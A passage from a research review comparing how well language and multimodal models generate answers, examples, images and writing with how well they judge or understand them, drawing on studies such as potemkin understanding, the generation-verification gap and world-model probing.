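The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its figures, because a grader that accepts everything is right whenever the answer is right. PaLM-2 graded better than it answered, but it isn't a clear exception to the paradox, because it could have graded equally well by accepting every answer. On questions it had answered correctly itself, it accepted 262 of 313 wrong answers from other models. GPT-3.5 would have scored higher by accepting everything, and only GPT-4's grades were clearly informative.

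GPT-4's own shortfall came from grading Vicuna's answers. It graded GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 with 88% and 87% accuracy, about as well as it answered questions itself, but Vicuna with only 64%. Vicuna often answered a question and then made up new ones, and the graders variously marked similar answers like this as incorrect, partly correct or "I don't know". People might also disagree about how to mark a right answer followed by nonsense.

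The results are more revealing when limited to questions that the grader had answered correctly, because the grader evidently knew the answer. Oh and colleagues expected perfect grading on these questions and reported an accuracy of 80% to 90%, but their counts of right and wrong grades give 77% to 79%. GPT-4 also failed to mark about 8% of its own correct answers as correct. Vicuna's rambling can't explain that, and a person who had just answered a trivia question would seldom reject the same answer. These models could therefore produce correct answers without always recognising them as correct.

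The models often accepted right answers to questions they had got wrong. Oh and colleagues considered this equally paradoxical, but it is less strange, since most people have failed to recall an actor's name and then recognised it at once when someone else mentioned it.

### Exams that work for people

All these tests assume that a few questions can reveal whether someone understands. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is justified for people because they misunderstand things in few and predictable ways. Someone who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can find the mistake with a couple of well-chosen questions.

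They state this formally for a concept such as the haiku. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to the concept, including poems and possible definitions. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings for which the following is true:

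if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who gets the whole keystone right must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people hold only three views of the haiku: the correct one, one in which the middle line has eight syllables, and one in which any three-line poem counts. A single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is then a keystone, because only people with the correct view will reject it.

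A language model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. Asked whether a poem is a haiku, it might correctly say no, but only because the poem doesn't mention nature. It would pass the test and then reject a good haiku about trains. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models if models have the same possible misunderstandings as people, though it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack.

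A high score on a sample of exam questions is good evidence that a model will do well on more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't establish that the model will do well on the different tasks that an examiner expects a person with that score to manage.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common potemkins are using 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then tested whether the models could classify examples of the concept, generate an example under given constraints, and edit an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting it.

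GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a four-line poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

A model's potemkin rate is the share of tasks it fails on concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate isn't a simple percentage, because a model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate, so that guessing gives a score of 1. A rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled, so the models failed about 40% of those tasks. (Another version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper gives the overall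 classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models listed beneath it still average 0.55.)

Results differ greatly between subjects, which the overall rates don't show. The next table gives the average results for the seven models, with the classification rates converted back into ordinary error percentages.

| Subject | Errors in classifying | Errors in generating | Errors in editing |
|---|---|---|---|
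| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The results for psychological biases resemble the generative AI paradox, because the models usually wrote acceptable examples of a bias but did poorly at recognising one. In game theory they were better at classifying than generating, and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL, failed every generation task. A general rule that models generate better than they understand doesn't predict this difference between subjects.

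Differences between the tasks may account for much of this. For the biases, the models classified posts from the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement. A fourth psychologist would presumably disagree with the panel sometimes, so part of the 35% may be ordinary disagreement. Mancoridis and colleagues don't report how often the three agreed.

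The game-theory examples had definite answers, but the models also had to satisfy extra constraints, so they could fail a task even if they understood the concept. One prompt might ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can gain without another losing) and no repeated numbers. A model that understood Pareto optimality could still fail by miscounting. One possible constraint for a symmetric game was that no number appear twice across both players' payoffs. Taken literally, this is impossible, because in a symmetric game players who choose the same action receive the same payoff. Symmetric games were only one of the 32 concepts, however.

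The generation figures also come from very little data, because each model gave only one response per concept. Each model's overall rate has a standard error of about 9 points, and its rates within single subjects are even less certain.

The good work in this experiment was the definitions. A failed generation task isn't a case of good work without understanding, because the output was bad. Pretraining text contains many definitions of a haiku or a Nash equilibrium, and a model can produce a good one by matching that text closely. Using the concept in a new example is harder to do from memory. We would expect this difference if the amount of training text helps explain why models produce things they can't use.

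### Would people have done better?

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give the models' combinations of right and wrong answers, but they didn't test this by giving people the same tasks. They judged "qualitatively" that the tasks weren't too hard, and printed a selection of mistakes that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make, such as the failed rhyme. Each example is persuasive, but the researchers picked them to make that point, so the examples don't show how often people who can define Pareto optimality would fail to construct the table of payoffs.

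*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study for this missing comparison. It also disputes the claim that people who can define a concept understand it, since students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to apply them. If so, definitions fail the researchers' own requirement for a test of understanding, and a model that can define a concept but not use it is failing more as a poor student does than in some non-human way.

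Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran a simulation with larger keystones, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify up to four examples correctly. They counted the concept as understood if the model then got ten more classification questions right. They report that the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with a definition alone to 0.40 with four examples, a gain they consider modest although it more than doubles the share.

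Ten correct answers in a row is also a strict standard. A person who was right 95% of the time would meet it only 60% of the time, and a model that was right 72.5% of the time on every concept would meet it only 4% of the time. The models met it 19% of the time, which suggests that their mistakes cluster in some concepts, while they classify others reliably. Like people, a model may understand some concepts, such as slant rhyme, and not others, such as hyperbaton.

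The LessWrong post's author also objects to the doubling of error rates, suspecting that it makes the results look worse. The doubling is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, but readers could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models were wrong more than half the time. However, the post wrongly halves all three rates, including those for generating and editing, which the researchers never doubled. It therefore gives the failure rate for generation as 20% instead of 40%. Even with these lower numbers, the author accepts that the models generalise badly and guesses that people would do better. That guess is probably right for simple rhymes but could easily be wrong for constrained examples from game theory.

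### Models that disagree with themselves

Some of these problems disappear if researchers test only whether a model is consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues did this with what they call an incoherence test. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then had each model classify its own items in a separate conversation. They counted every mismatch and again doubled the rate. The test needs no expert labels or human comparison, because a mismatch means the model made a mistake in at least one of the two steps.

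The overall score was 0.22, or mismatches in 11% of cases, but scores varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. In game theory, Claude scored 1.04, which means its answers were slightly less consistent with each other than guesses would have been. Models trained to reason before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. This would be expected if writing out intermediate steps lets a model check a candidate against the definition.

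A model with a fixed misconception can be consistent and still wrong, but consistency helps to interpret the earlier failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every constrained generation task in game theory, yet its classifications conflicted with only 8% of its own unconstrained examples. Either it applied the same misconception in both steps, or it could produce ordinary examples but not ones that met the constraints. The second explanation seems more likely, because Gemini also correctly classified more than 80% of the researchers' game-theory examples.

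Mancoridis and colleagues used a similar idea to estimate automatically how often potemkins occur. They started with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers, and the researchers counted a potemkin whenever it rejected an answer meant to be right or accepted one meant to be wrong.

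In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. The model then graded its own answer as incorrect.

The overall rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If the grader rejects an answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, and both count as failures to understand. If the grader accepts a wrong answer, the procedure records no failure, so the true rate could be higher.

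The bound holds only if every such mistake is a misunderstanding of the concept. The grader was told to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was completely correct, so it might reject a right answer because of a clumsy explanation. A model told to insert an error into an answer might also leave it correct, and then rightly accept it even though the researchers had counted it as wrong. And a related question about a physics concept may require arithmetic, where a model can make a real mistake without misunderstanding the physics.

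That may explain why the reasoning models, which hardly ever disagreed with their own examples, did badly here. The LessWrong post points out this puzzle but doesn't solve it. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower incoherence score than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the extra reasoning training (0.04 against 0.13), but a higher rate on the automated test (0.50 against 0.38). It was also slightly better than V3 at classifying, about the same at generating and clearly worse at editing. Reasoning training therefore seems to have made the model more consistent about simple examples without making it generally better at using the concepts it could define.

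### How old the results are

None of these figures comes from a current model. The count of 10 datasets out of 13, the 19% on hard news summaries, the image results and Oh and colleagues' trivia results come from systems available in 2023. The potemkin rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025. These results are still counterexamples to the idea that anything able to write a good answer must be able to recognise one, but they can't be used to estimate how large the gap is now.

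There is some reason to expect that the gap between what models can generate and what they understand has narrowed. West and colleagues often found a wider gap for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, and predicted that weaker models would show the paradox more strongly. The reasoning models' low incoherence scores also suggest a narrower gap. But DeepSeek-R1's results were mixed, so different kinds of understanding may not all improve together.

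Repeating the old tests on new models would also be misleading, because most of the questions and answers are public and may now be in the training data. A model could then classify an example correctly because it had already seen the label. The interrogative and incoherence tests avoid this problem because the model writes new material each time. If people did the same tasks, these tests would also provide the comparison with humans that both West and colleagues and Mancoridis and colleagues had to assume.

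## When judging runs ahead of generating, and when it lags

Developers who want a language model to improve itself often have it write many answers and pick out the good ones, then train it on those. Work on this method usually assumes that models check answers better than they produce them, which seems to be the reverse of the generative AI paradox. Researchers call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the generation-verification gap.

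These findings conflict less than they seem to, because West and colleagues compared a model with a person, not the model's generating score with its judging score. But in some studies, the same model did judge less well than it generated. GPT-4 graded trivia answers less accurately than it answered the questions, and the models in the potemkin study wrote acceptable examples of psychological biases more often than they recognised such examples.

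Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that researchers have used one name for at least three different gaps. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking one. An aesthetic gap is the difference between making something good and seeing that it is good, as when a reader admires prose that she couldn't write. Facts and computations have right answers to score against, but aesthetic work usually has only other people's opinions.

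### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts in subjects such as medicine and politics, so that none could have been in a model's earlier training data. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained two sizes of model from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on ten differently worded sentences per fact. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to name the cure, say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and say whether a wrong candidate was. The training text stated the facts but never included these questions.

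The models consistently learned to check a fact before they learned to produce it. For a while, a model could score well above chance on the yes-or-no questions and still almost never name the cure. This gap usually shrank with more training, although it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss could fall steadily without showing when the gap opened or closed.

A model needs less information to recognise an answer than to produce it. Suppose a half-trained model gives the correct answer, Hoibalbali, a probability of 5% and a familiar drug 20%. It will usually name something other than Hoibalbali. But if almost every other name has a probability far below 5%, the model's probabilities already separate Hoibalbali from most wrong candidates. Kalai and colleagues' bound also supports this, since it implies that a calibrated model's error rate in generating is at least roughly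 twice its error rate in classifying.

Further training on unrelated facts widened the gap again. The models soon could no longer name the cure, while their accuracy at checking fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

The researchers also rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer. The models then produced the new answer when asked, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Accepting both is less strange when both could be true. A disease can have two cures, and the new sentences never said that the old cure had stopped working. But if the fact concerned who holds an office, a person would see that the new answer ruled out the old one.

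The researchers tested whether larger models behave in the same way by asking GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, both since superseded, about real events from 2002 to 2024. The questions covered stock-index closing prices, which many sources repeat; basketball scores, which fewer sources repeat; and winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about. The models could neither produce nor check the most obscure facts, could check but not produce better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. They never fully managed both for lottery numbers from any year.

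On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, one is right, and they ask GPT-5.4 about each version separately. If its two judgements are independent, it should accept only the right score 70% of the time (80% of 88%) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (20% of 12%).

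More reasoning before answering didn't close the gap, and smaller versions of the same models had wider gaps. The researchers also looked for a multi-verse state in pop charts, which change every week. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than to reject another song from the top ten. This could be a sign of the same confusion, but a song from a neighbouring week is also a harder wrong answer to rule out.

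People also find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it, a gap psychologists have studied for decades. The order in which models learn to judge and to generate facts therefore makes them look more like people.

### Finding a solution and checking one

Anyone can confirm in one step that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Someone given only 8,051 and asked for its factors might divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed at 83, the twenty-third prime. For larger numbers the search grows enormously, while the multiplication stays easy. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of those that are also quick to solve. Davidson and colleagues trace the computational gap to this distinction and describe finding solutions as provably harder for many problems. But nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most computer scientists expect that they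 do.

A simple formula gives the benefit of checking:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems, so the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 7. If it accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the ratio of those rates is 4.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio shows that 66% of the accepted answers are right, so training on them gives the model better examples than its average answer. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the share of right answers unchanged. For GPT-5.4 on the basketball scores, the ratio was about 6.7.

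*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this benefit systematically. It defined the gap as how much a model's results improve when it filters its own answers, and found that a version of this measure grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

For self-improvement, Davidson and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy at producing answers from its accuracy at checking them. A model that is right 20% of the time and rejects all its own answers would check correctly 80% of the time. That gives a gap of 60 points, but the model would have no accepted answers to train on. For questions from users, they avoid this problem by instead subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the same verdict.

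The advantage of checking over generating also depends on how efficient the check is. A program can test a pair of factors or a Lean proof, but a reader of an ordinary written proof has to follow every step and may miss an error.

### Models that know more than they can draw

West and colleagues used separate systems to make images and to answer questions about them. Since then, developers have built unified multimodal models, which do both. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 646 questions that such a model can answer either in words or with a picture. One question is who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, which the model can answer with a name or a portrait. In another, the model gets a picture of three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers. GPT-5-mini marked the answers,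 and its marks agreed with people's on 92% of a sample of 200.

The table gives the results for BAGEL, an open model. The last column is the product of the two success rates, which is the share of questions BAGEL would get right in both words and pictures if success in one were unrelated to success in the other.

| Type of question | Right in words | Right as a picture | Right both ways | Both, if unrelated |
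|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| Counting | 17% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Editing instructions | 59% | 76% | 46% | 45% |
| Reasoning | 36% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

BAGEL usually did better in words than in pictures, and the overlap between the questions it got right each way was hardly larger than chance would produce. If both kinds of answer drew on the same knowledge, it should have been able to answer in words most of the questions it could answer with a picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was similar on world knowledge. It got 95% of questions right in words, 63% in pictures and 59% both ways, about what you would expect if the two were unrelated.

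OpenAI's entry had more overlap on reasoning. It got 51% of the questions right both ways, compared with the 41% that unrelated answers would give. But in the examples that Wang and colleagues print, GPT-5-mini wrote the words and GPT-Image-1 made the pictures, so the overlap may have arisen because the same questions were hard for both systems.

BAGEL and Gemini handled editing instructions better in pictures than in words. OmniGen2, an open model, got 56% right in pictures and only 10% in words. Developers probably train these models on many edited images and few written accounts of what an edit should change.

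Wang and colleagues also trained three open models on about 100 new or altered facts, such as captions in which an apple replaced a banana. Training a model to answer in words hardly changed its pictures, and training on pictures hardly changed its answers. They tested this on only about 20 facts, but the effect was large. One of the models, Show-o, learned the altered facts much faster in words than in pictures.

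Poor drawing can make a picture wrong even when the model has the right answer. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by asking for pictures that are easy to draw. In one prompt they asked for 3 − 2 erasers, and no answer in the set is above six. In others they set up a code, such as A for 1 and 1 for a cat, and asked for the animal that A represents.

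BAGEL averaged 0.03 out of 1 on these tasks, but 0.51 when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing. So it could work out and draw many of the answers, but only when it reasoned in words first. Three other open models, tested only without written reasoning, scored 0.05 or less.

The code prompts came in pairs that shared a code but had different answers, and a model had to get both right. A model that picked one of the two possible objects at random would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. BAGEL without written reasoning succeeded on none, so it can't have been guessing. It may have drawn the same object for both prompts in a pair.

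Niu and colleagues then used the model's better judgement to improve its drawing. BAGEL wrote out its reasoning and drew pictures, checked which pictures matched the instructions, and trained on the matching ones with the written reasoning removed. Its score without written reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29 on the simplest arithmetic prompts and from 0 to 0.69 on the simplest codes. Training directly on harder codes failed because the model learned to draw the same object every time, which was right half the time. Training on simple codes first and then harder ones worked better.

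The models also had trouble using new facts in their pictures. The researchers taught them about fictional characters in text, including Kaelorix, whose favourite fruit is the strawberry, and confirmed with written questions that they had learned the facts. Given a character's name and asked to draw the character or their favourite fruit or flower, BAGEL was right 10% of the time, or 63% if it reasoned in writing first. Given a description and asked to draw the matching character, it was right 0% of the time, or 15% with written reasoning.

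In these experiments BAGEL had knowledge that it couldn't use in its pictures, which is the reverse of what West and colleagues proposed. The experiments also suggest that putting judging and generating in one network doesn't ensure that what the network has learned is available to both.

### Judging writing

In writing, though, models are often better at generating than at judging. Fine-tuned models can produce short passages that trained readers prefer to those of skilled writers, but most models are poor at predicting which of two texts people will like better.

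*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts that 20 models wrote in English or Chinese, in genres from advertising to poetry. The researchers screened out texts with serious errors so that judges couldn't simply pick the one without mistakes. Trained annotators scored each text for creative quality, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

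Fourteen language models agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, but individual models varied widely. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% on 1,200 English pairs and OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on 600 Chinese pairs, both too far from 50% to be luck. A judge that scores well below chance can tell the texts apart but prefers the wrong ones, as GPT-4 may have done when it chose the right news summary only 19% of the time.

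The researchers also stress that judges' accuracy varies widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 80% on English poetry but 35% on English scripts. Some of these differences are based on very few texts. The percentages for Chinese poetry are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably had only 11 pairs. The results for English scripts are more convincing, because 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them. The models apparently had similar preferences in scripts, which differed from the annotators'.

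Most models trained specifically to score answers did little better. Four that output only a score averaged 52.7%, although two of them have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best result came from a model with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. It agreed with the annotators 81.8% of the time in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues credit the reasoning, but two similar models that also reason first scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. The result suggests that a small model can learn to judge writing it probably couldn't produce.

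Model judges can also favour the style of machine-written text. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 from five recent models. On a scale of 1 to 5 for creativity, human readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the machine-written ones 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every machine-written story a 5. It also rated the machine-written stories higher on all 11 qualities the researchers asked about. Llama hadn't written any of the stories, so it wasn't favouring its own work.

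The judge's ratings of the human stories also correlated weakly with readers' ratings. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, and averages of so few ratings are too noisy for any judge to match closely. The readers may also have seen different texts from the judge. Stories were available in English and Italian, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in translation was comparing two sets of machine-written Italian. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, and a stronger one might have used more of the scale.

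### Judging graphic design

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten professional designers to compare posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. Five designers judged each pair on qualities such as typography, mood and colour. The researchers then tested six open models that accept images and three programs built to score pictures. The best of these agreed with the majority of the designers 54.3% of the time on average.

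One problem was that the order of the designs easily swayed the six models acting as judges. When the researchers swapped the two designs, the models chose the same position again in 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. When a model chose the same design both times, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time.

These scores aren't comparable with the much higher 74.1% that Zhu and colleagues give for a single designer. The designer's score is the share of the five votes that went to the winner, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority it is compared with. Five people tossing coins would score 69% on average by this formula, while a model that tossed a coin would score 50%.

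The reported votes allow a fairer estimate. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and split three to two on 46.6%. Comparing each designer with the majority of the other four, and counting a tie as half right, gives the average designer a score of about 60%. Two designers agreed on only about 58% of pairs on average. The best model judge was therefore about 6 points behind a designer, not 20. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, about the same as a designer. The researchers tested only open models, so the leading commercial ones may do better.

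### Judging research

An unrelated benchmark, also called *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher scored the two at least 2 points apart and felt strongly confident. Other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time.

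The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were too close to 50% to rule out guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. This is below chance, again because the model was using the wrong standard. The human scorers and the models were all told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

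Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower skill of spotting a flawed method in *SoundnessBench*. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and labelled each proposal sound or unsound from the reviewers' scores. On average, twelve models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. The ratio of these two rates, which is the one used in the formula for filtering, is only about 1.2.

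With a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. The average of their accuracies on sound and unsound proposals was 58.2%, compared with 58.9% with the ordinary prompt. The strict prompt made the models less willing to approve proposals but hardly changed how well they told sound ones from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, one of the most discerning judges with the ordinary prompt, rejected everything with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

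The reviewers had seen complete papers with results, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that weren't visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound.

The models in both benchmarks had to judge proposals without seeing any results. An agent needs this judgement less when results are easy to measure, because it can try many methods and keep the best. According to a LessWrong post about *TASTE*, it is uncertain how well good judgement in research with checkable results will carry over to research without them.

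### Which tasks favour judging

Much of the variation depends on how much choice the task leaves to whoever produces the answer. A question about a basketball score has one right answer, and so does a prompt for as many erasers as 3 − 2. A model that doesn't know the answer can't work around the gap, so checking or explaining is easier than producing. A model writing a summary, however, can leave out any fact it is unsure of, much as the learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem can restrict itself to safe strings. A checker has to judge whatever facts the summary contains, including a name that someone has subtly changed.

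This would also explain why models in the potemkin study were better at writing examples than at classifying them for psychological biases, where they could choose freely, but worse in game theory, where strict constraints left them little choice. The editing instructions in Wang and colleagues' study are an exception. They also restrict the answer, yet several models did better with pictures than with words.

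The factual gap opens when a fact appears a few times in the training text and closes when it appears often. For writing, design and research proposals, the judge must also use the same standard as the people it is supposed to match. Some of the worst scores came from models that consistently applied a different standard. Results from the small models trained on people's preferences suggest that training can at least partly correct this.

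None of the studies of writing, design or research proposals measured how well the judging models produced the same kind of work, so they don't directly measure the generation-verification gap. Their results also depend on how often people agree. Before discussion and filtering, the safety researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. If the researchers are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match one researcher's choice on only about 62% of pairs. Filtering raised agreement to 77% by keeping only the pairs on which a researcher saw a clear difference, so we don't know how models compare with people on closer decisions.

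## What a generator represents internally

When a model judges a kind of work badly, it may lack the necessary knowledge or fail to use knowledge it has. BAGEL, for example, could often work out what to draw if it first reasoned in words, but not otherwise. Test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers also examine activations, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. Many researchers look for a world model, an internal representation of how the things described or depicted are arranged and behave.

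### How to tell whether a model has a world model

Good output doesn't always require a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

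The most direct way to look for a world model is to record a model's activations on many inputs and train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some fact from them, such as which piece is on which square. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it, so researchers also change the activations to encode a different position and check whether the output changes to match.

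Researchers can also test whether a model's outputs fit one consistent world without looking inside the model. Vafa and colleagues' compression score measures whether the model allows exactly the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. Their distinction score measures whether sequences that lead to different positions differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only many moves later. The random Connect Four program fails the distinction test completely because it treats all positions alike.

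### Othello boards, rhymes and a diagnosis

In the board game Othello, each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on these lists. Probes could recover the board from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) calls this a landmark result, and *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites similar findings for transformers trained to solve mazes.

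The training games made a large difference. Vafa and colleagues applied their consistency tests to two of Li's models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. When two openings led to the same board, the championship model usually failed to treat them alike, and it broke down as soon as it was forced to play unusual moves. The synthetic model played almost perfectly even after such moves. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests. Skilled games cover only a small part of what can happen on a board, which may be why the championship model learned less about it.

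Researchers have also found useful internal structure in a general language model. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, it had active features (internal patterns that stand for something) for "rabbit" and "habit". The line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The training objective scores one token at a time, but the model had learned to prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

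Queloz and Beckmann discuss another case from the same study. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's leading answer was visual disturbances, which is medically sound. By tracing which features activated which, the researchers found that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. Associations between words that often appear together in medical texts could have produced the same answer without this intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the bile-duct disorders that the model had also represented as a possibility.

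This is good evidence that the diagnosis helped to produce the answer, but for only one prompt. The tracing method also works on a simplified copy of the model's computation and leaves part of it unexplained.

### What image generators encode

Researchers can test what some image generators recognise by using them as classifiers. They add noise to a picture and have the generator remove it several times, each time with a different caption. The caption that gives the smallest error is taken as the generator's classification. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) applied this test to Google's Imagen, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Imagen classified by shape 99% of the time, much as people do, whereas conventional image classifiers often go by texture. So training to generate pictures can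 give a model information that is also useful for recognising them. But the researchers had to extract this information from the generator's errors, so the result doesn't imply that a model could use it to answer a question.

*What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) looked for such unused information in six unified multimodal models. These models usually encode a picture in two ways. The understanding side uses an encoder trained to link pictures with language, and the generation side uses a code that preserves enough detail to rebuild the picture.

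The study used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small but meaningful way: an object, an attribute, a count or a spatial relation. For each pair, a control picture changed the same region by the same overall amount without changing its meaning, for instance by blurring it or altering the light. The study then measured how much the meaningful edit changed each code, relative to the control.

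For attributes in BAGEL, the generation-side code changed about 2.1 times as much for the meaningful edit as for the control, and the understanding-side code about 1.3 times as much. The generation side had the higher ratio in all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of edit. The difference was smallest for counts in DreamLLM, where the generation side's ratio was 9% higher, and largest for attributes in Lance, where it was three times as high. On average, 28% of the edits produced a strong response (more than twice the control) only on the generation side, and 2.5% only on the understanding side.

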